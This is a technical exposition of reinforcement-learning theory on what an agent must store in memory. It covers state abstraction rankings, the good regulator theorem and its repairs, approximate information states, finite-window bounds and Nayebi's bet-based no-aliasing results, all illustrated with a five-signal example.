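Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward, has long-standing methods for grouping situations that an agent need not tell apart. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared the main methods for problems in which the agent can see the state. A state abstraction groups the states and treats each group as a single state. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* restates the theory more briefly and distinguishes five kinds of abstraction by what they preserve. Each kind in the table preserves less than the one above it and so can merge more states. Planning here means solving the grouped problem by the usual backward computation, and Q-learning means estimating the value of each action from experience.

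| What the grouping preserves | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups (the model) | Optimal | Optimal |
| Value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Value of every action under optimal play | Optimal | Optimal |
| Best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal policy, but the estimates may not settle |
| Best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

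The last row fails because a grouping that preserves the best action can express an optimal policy, but planning with that grouping may not find it. Suppose two doors lead to two rooms, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 1. The best action in either room is to pick up the reward, so grouping by best action merges the rooms. Both doors then lead to the same merged room, and a planner has no reason to prefer one, although it could still follow the policy of taking the door to the 10 and picking it up.

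Walsh and colleagues compare three kinds of state summary in a grid world. Each state has two position coordinates, a color, and a counter, and the agent can change the color or the counter, for a penalty, without moving. The penalty for changing the counter is always the same, so a summary that preserves the value of every action drops the counter. It has to keep the color, because the penalty for changing the color depends on the current color, even though changing it is never optimal. A summary that preserves only the best action and its value drops the color too. One that preserves only the best action also drops one of the coordinates. It is the smallest of the three, but planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

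In the five-signal problem, nearly all the merging happens at the bottom of the ranking. Once all five signals are in, the value of answering "A" is the probability of A. Any summary that preserves the values therefore keeps all six beliefs apart, even if it preserves only the best answer and that answer's value. A summary can reduce them to two only if it preserves just the best answer. So an agent that learns by estimating how good its answers are has to separate beliefs that an agent selected only for its answers can merge. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which adjusts a policy directly without estimating values, may still work when only the best action is preserved. The blind search over tables of answers is a form of policy search.

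*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends the ranking from visible states to histories and compares three kinds of summary. A belief-type summary predicts the expected reward and the next observation, and can be updated. A self-predictive summary predicts the expected reward and its own next value, which makes it an information state in Sinha and Mahajan's sense. A value-preserving summary determines how good each action is under optimal play. Every belief-type summary is self-predictive and every self-predictive summary preserves values, but the converses are false. In the rain example, a belief-type summary must include the weather to predict the foggy window, while a self-predictive one can leave the weather out. Ivanov orders finite memories similarly and adds a bottom level, at which a memory preserves only optimal behavior.

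Ni and colleagues observe that self-prediction is useless by itself, because a summary that never changes predicts itself perfectly. But they prove that if a summary predicts itself and also preserves optimal values, it predicts rewards too. The value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so an agent that can predict the total and the value of what follows can get the expected reward by subtraction.

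Whether a summary must be updatable also depends on how the agent is built. Ni and colleagues point out that a recurrent network updates its summary step by step by construction, but a transformer, the design behind most current language models, does not. A transformer can reprocess its whole input at each step. With all five signals in its input, it could compute which side is ahead without having kept a count, so the argument that the sign cannot be updated applies to it only when the history is longer than its maximum input.

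A summary coarser than the belief is smaller but generally harder to find. An agent with a model of its world can compute the belief by Bayes' rule without knowing which actions are good, but to find out which histories share a best action, it generally has to know the best actions already. Walsh and colleagues call the time needed to find the value-preserving groupings "daunting" because one has to solve the original problem first, and they justify spending it by reusing the grouping on related problems. Jong and Stone, in a talk on state abstraction, say that discovering structure of this kind is harder than learning a policy, and they also propose finding it in easy problems and transferring it to hard ones. The tiger controller's designers likewise solved the problem over beliefs first and then removed the beliefs from the solution.

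A self-predictive summary is difficult to learn partly because the prediction target is the summary's own next value, which moves whenever training changes the summary. An agent that predicts observations has a fixed target in its data. An agent may therefore find it easier to learn a summary that is richer than its task requires, although it has no task-related reason to keep the extra detail once it has learned to act well.

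## The good regulator theorem and the conditions that force a stored posterior

The good regulator theorem, often quoted as proof that a good controller must model what it controls, comes from cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to prove that building a model is necessary, not just one option among several. With such a proof, an engineer designing airport traffic control could start by building a model without fearing that it was a waste of time, and neurophysiologists would know that the brain, which regulates its owner's chances of survival, has to model its environment.

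### What the 1970 proof shows

The setup has three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random. R is the regulator's action, and Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by the probability that it takes each action in each state. Z is the outcome, which R and S together determine. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat, where S is the outdoor temperature, R is the choice of heating or cooling, and Z is the room temperature.

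A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 if one outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, R = h(S), so the regulator always responds to the same state with the same action.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes takes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂, where z₁ is at least as probable overall as z₂. If the regulator took r₁ instead of r₂ whenever it was in state s, z₁ would gain exactly the probability that z₂ lost. Making the two probabilities more unequal in this way lowers the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomize only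 between actions that lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one of these actions for each state doesn't change the outcomes, and it gives a function from states to actions.

*A Straightforward Explanation* gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always gets outcome z₁. In the third, it chooses with equal probability between an action that leads to z₁ and one that leads to z₃. Outcome z₁ then has probability 5/6 and z₃ has probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the action that leads to z₁, the entropy falls to zero.

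Conant and Ashby concede that a regulator with unneeded randomness can be just as successful without being a model, though they call it "unnecessarily complex". Their title's claim about every good regulator is therefore too broad even by their own account.

The result is also weak for the simplest regulators. The proof assumes that the regulator sees S exactly and responds to nothing else except random noise, so once the noise is removed, its action must be a function of S. As Wentworth points out, a regulator that merely copies its input to its output would count as a model. So would one that always takes the same action. Conant and Ashby call the regulator "isomorphic" with the system in their abstract, which normally means a one-to-one match that loses nothing, but the function h may assign the same action to every state.

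Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a bad outcome can be predictable. Suppose an agent can see whether the state is A or B. Always naming the wrong state gives an entropy of zero, just as always naming the right one does, so both regulators are optimal by this measure. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that lets them fill makes the outcome predictable, so it counts as good.

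Wentworth replied that one can turn a problem of maximizing utility into one of minimizing entropy. The construction shifts the utility U so that it is always negative and defines Z as a random variable whose entropy is −U bits given U. The average of this conditional entropy is −E[U], so minimizing it maximizes expected utility. But the theorem concerns the overall entropy of Z, which also counts uncertainty about U, so an agent that minimizes it may turn down a gamble with a higher expected utility. In any case, Wentworth accepts that the 1970 proof does not cover this construction.

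People still use the strong reading. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on whether computation could produce consciousness, denies that the theorem supports claims about experience but accepts that regulation requires an internal model. It says that a thermostat, for example, contains one. An ordinary thermostat responds to room temperature, the quantity it regulates. Conant and Ashby say that their theorem also covers such feedback, but Wentworth remarks that the theorem is trivial in this case.

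Other researchers are more careful about the theorem. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) credits Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper with the idea of defining a model by a structural match, but sets the theorem aside because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that the existing proofs cover only limited settings. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues write that Conant and Ashby do not strictly show what their title claims, even in their own terms. They add that research on artificial life has produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

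### From the state to the posterior

Wentworth's first repair drops the assumption that the regulator sees the state. The regulator now receives data x, which may say little about the state s, and chooses the action r with the highest expected utility:

Σₛ P(s | x) u(s, r)

The data enter this sum only through the posterior P(s | x), so a regulator gains nothing by responding differently to data with the same posterior. Every simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function of the posterior.

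This is the sufficiency of beliefs again, for a problem with a single decision, and even the table with 32 rows satisfies it.

Wentworth was unsure whether the same result holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves that it does, and also allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has acted. The entropy case is difficult because the regulator can't treat each observation separately. Suppose there are two equally likely observations, and after either one the regulator can make the outcome 1 or 2 for certain. Each choice on its own has zero entropy, but the overall entropy is zero only if the regulator makes the same choice after both observations. If it makes different choices, the overall entropy is 1 bit.

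To prove the result, hold fixed what the regulator does after every observation except one, and suppose that after this one it takes r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. Let D₁ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took r₁ there, and D₂ the distribution if it always took r₂. The actual distribution is the mixture qD₁ + (1 − q)D₂. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and strictly greater if the parts differ. So randomizing is worse than always taking the better action, unless D₁ and D₂ are identical. The action of an optimal regulator without needless randomness is therefore a function of the observation. Responding differently to two observations with the same posterior has the same effect on the outcomes as randomizing after a single observation, so by the same argument the action is a function of the posterior.

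The post describes this theorem, the 1970 original, and Wentworth's first repair as behavioral results. They concern how the regulator's outputs depend on its inputs and do not determine the internal structure that produces those outputs.

Virgo and colleagues respond to this gap by treating a model as something that an observer attributes to the agent. The agent and its environment each have a state, and a good regulator can keep the pair of states within a "good set" forever if the pair begins in a suitable starting set. For each agent state, the observer can list the environment states paired with it in the starting set and treat that list as what the agent considers possible. These attributed beliefs change consistently as the agent receives sensor input. Every good regulator has such an interpretation, but it may be trivial. For example, an agent with a single internal state has a single,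 unchanging belief, such as "A or B". Virgo and colleagues stress that a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system.

### Two rounds of data

Wentworth's stronger theorem does concern something inside the agent. The agent first receives data x and stores a memory m(x). It then loses access to x, receives later data y, and has to choose its action from m(x) and y alone. The later data determine the "game", meaning how the agent's action and the state of the world combine to produce a payoff.

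After seeing x, the agent in effect needs a plan π that assigns an action to every possible y. The expected utility of a plan is

Σₛ P(s | x) Σᵧ P(y | s) u(s, y, π(y))

This formula assumes that the later data depend on the earlier data only through the state. Only the first factor contains x, so the posterior alone determines which plan is best. Wentworth assumes that each posterior has exactly one best plan.

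Suppose that the set of games is rich, meaning that for any two different posteriors there is at least one y after which the best actions differ. Suppose also that the agent stores the same memory after two sets of data, x and x′, that have different posteriors. When a y arrives for which the best actions differ, the agent acts the same way in both cases because its memory and the later data are the same, so in at least one case its action is not the best one. An optimal agent must therefore store different memories for different posteriors. This separation half of the proof makes no assumption about the size of the memory.

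Minimality implies that the agent stores x and x′ the same way whenever they have the same posterior. The same plan is best after both, so an agent that stored them differently could merge the two memories and lose nothing. If the memory contains as little information as optimal play allows, the agent has already made every such merger. Together with the other half of the argument, this gives a one-to-one match between memories and posteriors.

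The five-signal example shows how the choice of games affects the result. After four signals, the probability of A is 0.033, 0.155, 0.5, 0.845 or 0.967. In the original problem, the agent names the state after a fifth signal, so its best plan is to name A whether A leads by two or four. If the agent instead chooses between a bet that wins if the state is A and a lottery that wins with probability 0.9, it should take the bet when A leads by four (0.967) and the lottery when A leads by two (0.845). An agent that stored only "A is ahead" can't choose correctly in both cases.

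This one lottery is not a rich set of games, because the best choice depends only on whether the probability of A is above 0.9, so two memory states are enough. But suppose the lottery's chance of winning can be 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, and the agent learns which only after the signals are gone. At least one of these numbers lies between any two of the five posteriors, and for that lottery the two posteriors require different choices, so the agent needs at least five memory states.

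The table compares some memories the agent could keep after four signals. The entropy column gives the average information content of each memory.

| What the agent keeps | Memory states | Entropy of the memory | Optimal if a fifth signal follows | Optimal for all four lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four signals in order | 16 | 3.91 bits | Yes | Yes |
| The lead | 5 | 2.25 bits | Yes | Yes |
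| Which side is ahead, or a tie | 3 | 1.57 bits | Yes | No |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits | No | No |

Storing the raw history meets the separation requirement but is not minimal, because it uses six memory states for the six ways of reaching a tie.

### Testing the conditions

Each of Wentworth's four conditions rules out agents that act well without keeping the posterior:

| Condition | Its role in the proof | An agent that escapes without it |
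|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions are optimal | It cannot afford the wrong choice in any game | One that merges two posteriors and accepts the loss |
| Data arrive in two stages, and the agent must carry the first forward | There is a memory to reason about | One that still has the signals in view when it chooses |
| The agent stores as little as optimal play allows | Histories with the same posterior share a memory | One that stores the raw history |
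| For any two posteriors, some game has different best choices | Different posteriors need different memories | One that plays only the original game and stores three classes |

The two-stage condition depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. An agent that writes the signals on paper and rereads them before choosing still has access to the first data. If the paper counts as part of its memory, the agent has stored the raw history and is not minimal, but if the paper counts as part of the later data, the agent may need no memory at all.

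Whether a memory is minimal depends on how one measures it. If the agent stores the lead together with the result of its own coin toss, its memory contains no more information about the signals than the lead does, yet it has ten memory states for five posteriors. Memory states and posteriors match one-to-one if the agent minimizes the entropy of the memory itself, which includes the coin toss, or if its memory is a fixed function of the data, which rules out storing the coin toss. The theorem assumes minimality and does not establish whether training produces minimal memories.

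The richness condition can always be met. If two posteriors differ, they give some state different probabilities. Given a choice between betting on that state and taking a lottery whose chance of winning lies between those probabilities, the agent will bet under one posterior and take the lottery under the other. Offering bets on every state against every possible lottery therefore meets the condition in any environment. The posteriors must lead to different choices, and it isn't enough for the difference between them to matter to the agent. Wentworth made this correction when a commenter summarized the condition as every aspect of the state being relevant to the task. In the original game, the agent has a 96.7% chance of being right with a lead of four and an 84.5% chance with a lead of two. That difference matters to the agent but doesn't change its answer.

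Whether a set of games is rich also depends on the environment. If each signal were correct with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, the five posteriors after four signals would be 0.165, 0.308, 0.5, 0.692 and 0.835. None of the four lotteries falls between 0.308 and 0.692, so an optimal agent could store a tie and a two-signal lead for either side as one memory state. Three memory states would then be enough for the same lotteries that required five when signals were correct with probability 0.7.

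Another commenter on Wentworth's post doubts that the condition holds strictly for a neural network, because training data are unlikely to be varied enough for every possible difference in the posterior to call for different behavior. The commenter expects a weaker version to hold, in which the network increasingly stores the information that has affected its performance so far in training. Wentworth calls this basically correct, but adds that applying the theorem to a particular network requires care in deciding which parts count as the data, the memory and the system. The weaker version seems more plausible, but it doesn't imply that the network stores a posterior over everything that might matter later.

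Wentworth says that the result holds without a unique best plan because minimality can replace uniqueness, but does not write out the proof. The result does hold under a stronger richness condition: for any two different posteriors, the games must include one in which no single choice is best for both. It is not enough for the sets of best choices to differ. Suppose the lottery's chance of winning equals the probability of A after a lead of two. Either option is then best after that lead, but only the bet is best after a lead of four. The sets of best choices differ, yet an agent that bets on A after both leads is optimal and can merge them. Under the stronger condition, the separation half works as before, so each memory goes with only one posterior. The agent can then merge all the memories with the same posterior and follow one of the best plans.

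The theorem allows any encoding, so all 120 ways of assigning five labels to the five posteriors satisfy it. Wentworth's statement that the memory "definitely has to store exactly the posterior" is therefore true only in the sense that memory states and posteriors match one-to-one. For example, an agent that may face a lottery with any chance of winning can keep the same count of the lead whether signals are 0.7 or 0.6 reliable. After a lead of four, the optimal agent bets on A against any lottery with a chance of winning below 0.967 in the first environment and below 0.835 in the second. The memory is the same in both, so the probability can be recovered only from the memory together with the rule for using it. In the comments, Wentworth treats when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure, and not only its input-output behavior, as a separate and more promising problem.

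Optimality is the hardest condition to meet exactly. In the game with the single 0.9 lottery, an optimal agent wins 90.8% of the time. An agent that merges leads of two and four for A does best to take the lottery every time, and it wins 90.0% of the time. If this game comes up once in a hundred games, merging the two posteriors reduces the agent's wins by less than one in ten thousand games. The theorem excludes this agent, but a designer would need a very large number of games to tell the two agents apart by their scores.

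## What a near-optimal agent must keep apart in memory

No real agent is exactly optimal, so the practical question is how much an agent can forget for a given loss. Control theorists have proved that certain coarse memories cause little loss, while Nayebi proves that certain coarse memories must cause some. Neither result covers the many cases in between, including the five-signal example.

### What an agent can drop

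An agent that ignores the first two of the five signals and follows the majority of the last three is right 78.4% of the time, against 83.7% for the best policy. The loss comes entirely from games in which the two ignored signals agree with each other and would have overturned a two-to-one majority among the last three, which happens in 13.2% of games. In those games the agent is right with probability 0.3 instead of 0.7, which lowers its overall accuracy by 0.132 × 0.4, or about 5.3 percentage points.

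| Signals the agent uses | Chance of being right | Shortfall | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.837 | 0 | 0 |
| Last three or four | 0.784 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Last one or two | 0.700 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| None | 0.500 | 0.337 | 0.403 |

Normalized regret is the shortfall as a share of the best achievable performance, so 0.053 / 0.837 gives 0.063.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, built a general theory of such losses. An information state predicts the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does, and an approximate information state does so with a limited error. The agent has an estimate of the reward for every summary and action, which is never off by more than ε from the expected reward given the full history. It also has an estimated distribution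 over the next summary, which is never off by more than η. It then plans as if both estimates were correct. Sinha and Mahajan give the resulting bound on the agent's loss compared with the best policy that uses the full history:

loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × [ε + γ η ρ(V)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V is the value function the agent calculates from its own estimates, and ρ(V) measures how much V varies between summaries. If η is the total variation distance (twice the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event), ρ(V) is half the gap between V's highest and lowest values.

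The formula has a factor of 2 because the agent may overrate the action it picks by ε and underrate the best action by ε. A wrong forecast of the next summary matters only if some summaries are worth more than others, so ρ(V) multiplies η. The agent can make these errors again at every step, so the total is multiplied by 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10 and ρ(V) at most 5. If ε and η are both 0.01, the loss is at most 20 × (0.01 + 0.045) = 1.1. Most of that bound comes from errors in the forecasts.

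The bound is often very loose. For example, when two of the last three signals point to A, an agent that uses only those three gives an estimate of 0.7 for answering "A". The true probability is 0.927, 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the two signals it ignored, so the estimate can be off by 0.4. This game has only one real decision, so the bound is 2ε, or 0.8, but the actual loss is 0.053. The bound is much larger because it uses the worst history, while the agent's average score depends on how often each history occurs.

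A small loss also does not imply that the summary predicts well. When a correct "A" earns 100 and a correct "B" earns 1, always answering "A" is optimal. But the expected reward for "A" ranges from 1.4 to 98.6, and an agent with a single memory state must use one estimate for all of these cases. Even the best estimate can be off by about 49, so the bound allows a loss of about 97 when the real loss is zero. The theory of approximate information states therefore shows that a summary that predicts well guarantees good performance, but not the converse.

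Engineers can train agents to reduce these errors. Sinha and Mahajan describe recurrent networks trained on the usual reward-based objective plus a penalty, a weighted sum of ε² and η². The penalty significantly improved performance in the larger and more complicated grid-world tasks. This suggests that reward alone had not led those networks to a memory that predicts well, at least within the training they received. The same penalty made no measurable difference in another method, where part of the learner sees the true state during training.

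How much an agent loses by forgetting also depends on what other information it has. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of numbered cells, many of which look alike. In each cell, one of two actions earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. At γ = 0.9, the best fixed rule that reacts only to the current observation earns about 4.0 out of a possible 10. An agent with a clock can earn the full 10 without observing anything, because nothing in this world is random and the same sequence of actions is always right.

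### When old observations stop mattering

The simplest coarse memory is a window of the last N observations and actions. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, bound the loss from using such a window in discounted-cost problems.

An agent can compute its true belief by starting from its belief N steps ago and using Bayes' rule to process everything since. An agent that remembers only the last N steps lacks that starting belief. In Kara and Yüksel's construction, it starts from a fixed guess instead, runs the same update over those steps, and acts on the resulting approximate belief. They prove that the loss is at most a constant times the expected distance between the approximate and true beliefs, in the worst case over starting beliefs and past behavior.

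The distance is an average over what the agent might observe. Kara and Yüksel chose an average because, after a very unlikely run of observations, the two beliefs may remain far apart, however long the window. The average gives such runs little weight. Kara and Yüksel also point out that a designer can leave very unlikely windows out of the calculation, which helps because the number of possible windows grows quickly with their length. With two observations and three actions, a ten-step window has about 121 million possible contents.

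The distance shrinks as N grows if the effect of the starting belief wears off, a property called filter stability. Kara and Yüksel use a condition based on how much the rows of a probability table overlap. To find the overlap of two rows, take the smaller of the two entries in each column and add these up. The result is 0 if the rows have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Now take the smallest overlap between any two states, once for where the world goes next and once for what the agent observes, and define

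α = (1 − transition overlap) × (2 − observation overlap)

After N steps the expected distance is at most 2αᴺ, provided the guess does not rule out any state that is really possible. If α is below 1, the error falls exponentially with window length.

The five-signal example fails this condition. Its state never changes, so the transition overlap is 0. The observation rows, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), overlap by 0.6, so α is 1.4. If the state instead flips between A and B with probability 0.3 before each signal, the transition overlap is also 0.6 and α is 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. The bound on the distance is then 0.11 for a window of five and 0.006 for a window of ten. An agent in this world can safely forget old signals because the state has probably changed since they arrived.

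The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the state flips with probability 0.1, α is 1.12 and the bound gives no guarantee, though old signals still go out of date. Even when the state never flips, the evidence in a long enough window outweighs the starting guess.

A more serious restriction is that the theorem behind this loss bound requires heavy discounting. The discount factor must be below 1 / (4L + 1), where L measures how strongly a difference between two beliefs carries over to the next step. If L is 1, the limit is 0.2, so an outcome one step away counts less than a fifth as much as the same outcome now. In most problems of interest, agents discount the future much less.

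Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, in *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs*, cover the opposite extreme, where the agent minimizes its long-run average cost and the future counts fully. Under filter stability, a finite-window policy that is optimal for a discounted version of the problem is also nearly optimal for the average cost. Yu and Bertsekas had proved that near-optimal finite memories exist for such problems, but not how long a window has to be. Demirci and colleagues also give a condition, simple enough to check by hand, under which the best average cost is the same from every starting distribution. The condition requires a value below 1. The world that flips with probability 0.3 meets it with a value of 0.72, while the world that never flips has a value of 1.8 and does not.

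All of these results describe memories that are good enough. They do not show that an agent with some other memory must do badly.

### The cost of a wrong bet

Nayebi uses bets to prove results of that kind. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event, which is a set of observation sequences that could follow. After a given history, each test has a probability p that the event happens if the agent takes those actions. The predictive state of that history is the list of these probabilities for a family of tests. In a finite problem, the belief state determines the predictive state.

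Each test gives a fair bet in which the agent reports "yes" or "no", the test's actions take place, and the agent wins if its report was correct. The report has no effect on the environment. The agent's best possible chance of winning is max(p, 1 − p) = ½ + m, where m = |p − ½| is the test's margin. The margin ranges from 0, when the outcome is a coin flip, to ½, when it is certain.

Suppose the agent makes the worse bet with probability w. Its chance of winning is

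(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

and its normalized regret δ, the shortfall divided by ½ + m, is

δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Normalized regret equals the probability of the wrong bet times a factor that depends only on the margin. In the five-signal example, suppose the game ends by revealing the state, and the agent bets on whether it will be A. If A leads by two after four signals, the margin is 0.345 and the factor is 0.82, so an agent that bets wrongly one time in ten has a normalized regret of 0.082. With a lead of four, the factor is 0.97. With a tie, it is 0 because both bets are equally good.

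Regret therefore limits mistakes only where the margin is not too small. Nayebi uses γ for a minimum margin (from here on γ no longer means the discount factor) and defines

c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

Since the factor c grows with the margin, an agent makes the wrong bet with probability at most δ / c(γ) on any test whose margin is at least γ. If only the agent's average regret is known, its error rate across such tests is at most that average divided by both c(γ) and the share of tests with at least that margin. For example, c(0.25) is 0.667, so an agent with an average regret of 0.02, in an evaluation where half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, gets at most 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.667) = 6% of those bets wrong.

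### The no-aliasing theorem

To get from bets to memory, Nayebi considers random pairs of histories that end in the same observation, so the agent can't distinguish them by what it currently sees. A test separates a pair at margin γ if its event has probability at least ½ + γ after the first history and at most ½ − γ after the second. The aliased mass is the probability that both histories in a random pair lead to the same memory state and a random test separates the pair.

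If two histories have the same memory state, the agent answers "yes" with the same probability q after both. When a test separates them, "yes" is right after the first history and "no" is right after the second. The agent is then wrong with probability 1 − q in one case and q in the other, which averages to one half whatever q is. Each wrong bet has a margin of at least γ, so the average regret on such a pair is at least c(γ)/2. Regret is never negative on the remaining pairs and tests, so overall

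average regret ≥ (aliased mass) × c(γ) / 2

With γ = 0.25 and an aliased mass of 0.2, regret is at least 0.2 × 0.667 / 2 = 0.067. At that margin, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 can have an aliased mass of at most 0.03. The argument resembles the separation half of Wentworth's exact theorem, but it gives a lower bound on the regret from merging two histories and does not require the agent to be optimal.

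Consider an agent that keeps only the latest signal and bets on the state it indicates. Draw two five-signal histories at random from those that end in the same signal. With probability 0.190, the first favors A and the second favors B. With five signals, one side always leads by at least one, so every margin is at least 0.2, and c(0.2) is 0.571. The theorem therefore gives a regret of at least 0.190 × 0.571 / 2 = 0.054. The agent's actual regret is 0.172, which differs slightly from the 0.164 in the table above because Nayebi takes the ratio at each history and then averages. The theorem's bound is lower than the actual regret because it uses the smallest margin for every pair and leaves out the pairs in which the agent gets both histories wrong.

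### Why fair bets do not reveal the probability

An agent that merges leads of two and four in memory loses nothing on fair bets about the state. The probability of A is 0.845 after a lead of two and 0.967 after a lead of four, so "yes" is the better bet on A in both cases. Since no fair bet separates the two leads, the aliased mass is zero, and so is the bound.

The same difficulty arises in Nayebi's example of an agent that will observe either all 0s or all 1s. Its optimal bets show which is more likely, but not by how much.

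Richer tests can sometimes get around this. Suppose the signals continue after the fourth, and the event is that at least eight of the next eleven point to A. Its probability is about 0.57 if the state is A and 0.004 if it is B. The event has probability 0.551 after a lead of four and 0.482 after a lead of two, so the best fair bet is on the event in the first case and against it in the second. Merging the two leads loses little, though. The smaller margin is 0.018, which gives c(γ)/2 of only about 0.035, and this applies only when such a test comes up. Richer tests cannot help in Nayebi's example, because a single event settles everything that is still uncertain.

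### Threshold bets

To estimate the probability p of an event, Nayebi gives the agent a choice between betting on the event and taking a lottery that wins with probability λ. An optimal agent bets on the event when p is above λ and takes the lottery when p is below it. An observer offers this choice with K lotteries, with λ evenly spaced at (k − ½)/K for k from 1 to K, and estimates p as the fraction of choices in which the agent bets on the event.

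With K = 10, the lotteries win with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. After a lead of two, an optimal agent prefers betting on A to eight of the lotteries, so the estimate is 0.8, while the true value is 0.845. After a lead of four, it prefers betting on A to all ten, so the estimate is 1, while the true value is 0.967. Both errors are below 1/(2K) = 0.05, the largest error possible for an optimal agent.

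An agent that is nearly optimal may switch from the event to the lottery at some other value, p̂, instead of p. At each λ between the two, it gives up the difference between λ and p. If the lotteries cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, these losses form a triangle whose two short sides have length |p̂ − p|, so their total is (p̂ − p)²/2. The squared error of the estimate is therefore twice the loss. Nayebi's theorem includes the effect of a finite number of lotteries:

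average squared error ≤ 2δ + 1/(4K²)

where δ is the average normalized regret on the threshold bets. A single lottery at one half is the fair bet again. Even with δ = 0 it allows a squared error of 1/4, or an error of 0.5, so the estimate shows only which side of one half p is on. With ten lotteries and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.0045, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.067.

Because the bound is on the squared error, a small regret permits a rather large error. With δ = 0.01, the bound allows a typical error of 0.14 no matter how many lotteries there are, which is more than the difference between 0.845 and 0.967.

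The game with the single 0.9 lottery, in which an agent should bet on A after a lead of four but not after a lead of two, gives exact costs. An agent that merges the two leads must do the same thing after both:

- Taking the lottery after both loses 0.067 whenever A leads by four, which happens in 12.4% of games. The average cost is 0.008.
- Betting on A after both loses 0.055 whenever A leads by two, which happens in 24.4% of games. The average cost is 0.013.

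Taking the lottery is the better choice, but it still loses 0.008 in average success, a normalized regret of 0.009. An agent that merges the two leads can therefore pass an evaluation that allows 1% regret.

Adding lotteries reduces the loss from this merger. With the ten lotteries from 0.05 to 0.95, only those at 0.85 and 0.95 lie between the two probabilities, and each is close to one of them. An agent that merges the leads and acts on their average probability of 0.886 loses only about 0.0003 in average success. An observer would estimate 0.9 after either lead, which is off by 0.055 in one case and 0.067 in the other.

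The same calculation shows how coarse a nearly optimal memory can be. Suppose the lotteries cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly and the agent rounds its probability of A to the middle of one of five equal bands. The rounded value is never off by more than 0.1, so the agent's average loss is at most 0.1²/2 = 0.005. Ten bands reduce this to 0.00125. An exactly optimal agent facing these lotteries must keep every two beliefs apart, but if a loss of half a percentage point is acceptable, five memory states are enough at the moment of choice, whatever the beliefs are. The agent may need finer distinctions earlier to keep the rounded value up to date.

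### Recovering the update rule

An observer can also find out how the predictive state changes with new evidence if a further condition holds. Nayebi assumes that a finite list of core tests has linear dynamics, so that for each action and observation, a fixed matrix turns the core tests' current probabilities into the probabilities of compound tests ("this observation comes next, and then the core event happens").

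In the five-signal example, the core events can be "the state is A" and "the state is B", with probabilities b and 1 − b. The compound events "the next signal points to A, and the state is A" and "the next signal points to A, and the state is B" have probabilities 0.7b and 0.3(1 − b). An observer who estimates these probabilities from threshold bets after two histories with different beliefs can solve for 0.7 and 0.3, which give the reliability of the signals. If the agent answers only fair bets on the state after five signals, it makes the same choices for any reliability above one half, so an observer can't infer the reliability from them.

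Once 2δ + 1/(4K²) is small enough, the total squared error in the recovered matrices is at most a constant times that quantity. The constant can be large, because small errors in the estimates become large errors in the solution if the two histories lead to nearly the same belief. The observer must also be able to return the agent to chosen histories and offer it many bets after each. Nayebi suggests that this is realistic for restricted tasks that an evaluator can reset.

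### What low regret does not force

Low average regret only weakly constrains what an agent must remember for rare tests. Nayebi considers evaluations made up of several blocks of tests. If a block makes up a share s of all the tests, the aliased mass within it is at most 2δ / (s × c(γ)), where δ is the average regret over the whole evaluation and γ is the margin. For a block with a share of 1%, a regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.25, this limit is 3. Aliased mass can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem allows the agent to merge every pair of histories that only this block separates. The theorem rules this out only if the regret is below about 0.0033.

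The averages also depend on the evaluator's choice of distribution over histories, and an agent can fail completely on a history that almost never occurs without raising its average regret much. The same averaging lets Kara and Yüksel discard unlikely windows. This saves a designer memory, but it also means that low average regret gives the least evidence about what an agent keeps track of in unusual situations.

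Nayebi also requires the evaluation to include a minimum share of tests on which "yes" is clearly right and a minimum share on which "no" is. Otherwise, an agent that always reports "yes" could have very low regret in an evaluation where the events nearly always happen.

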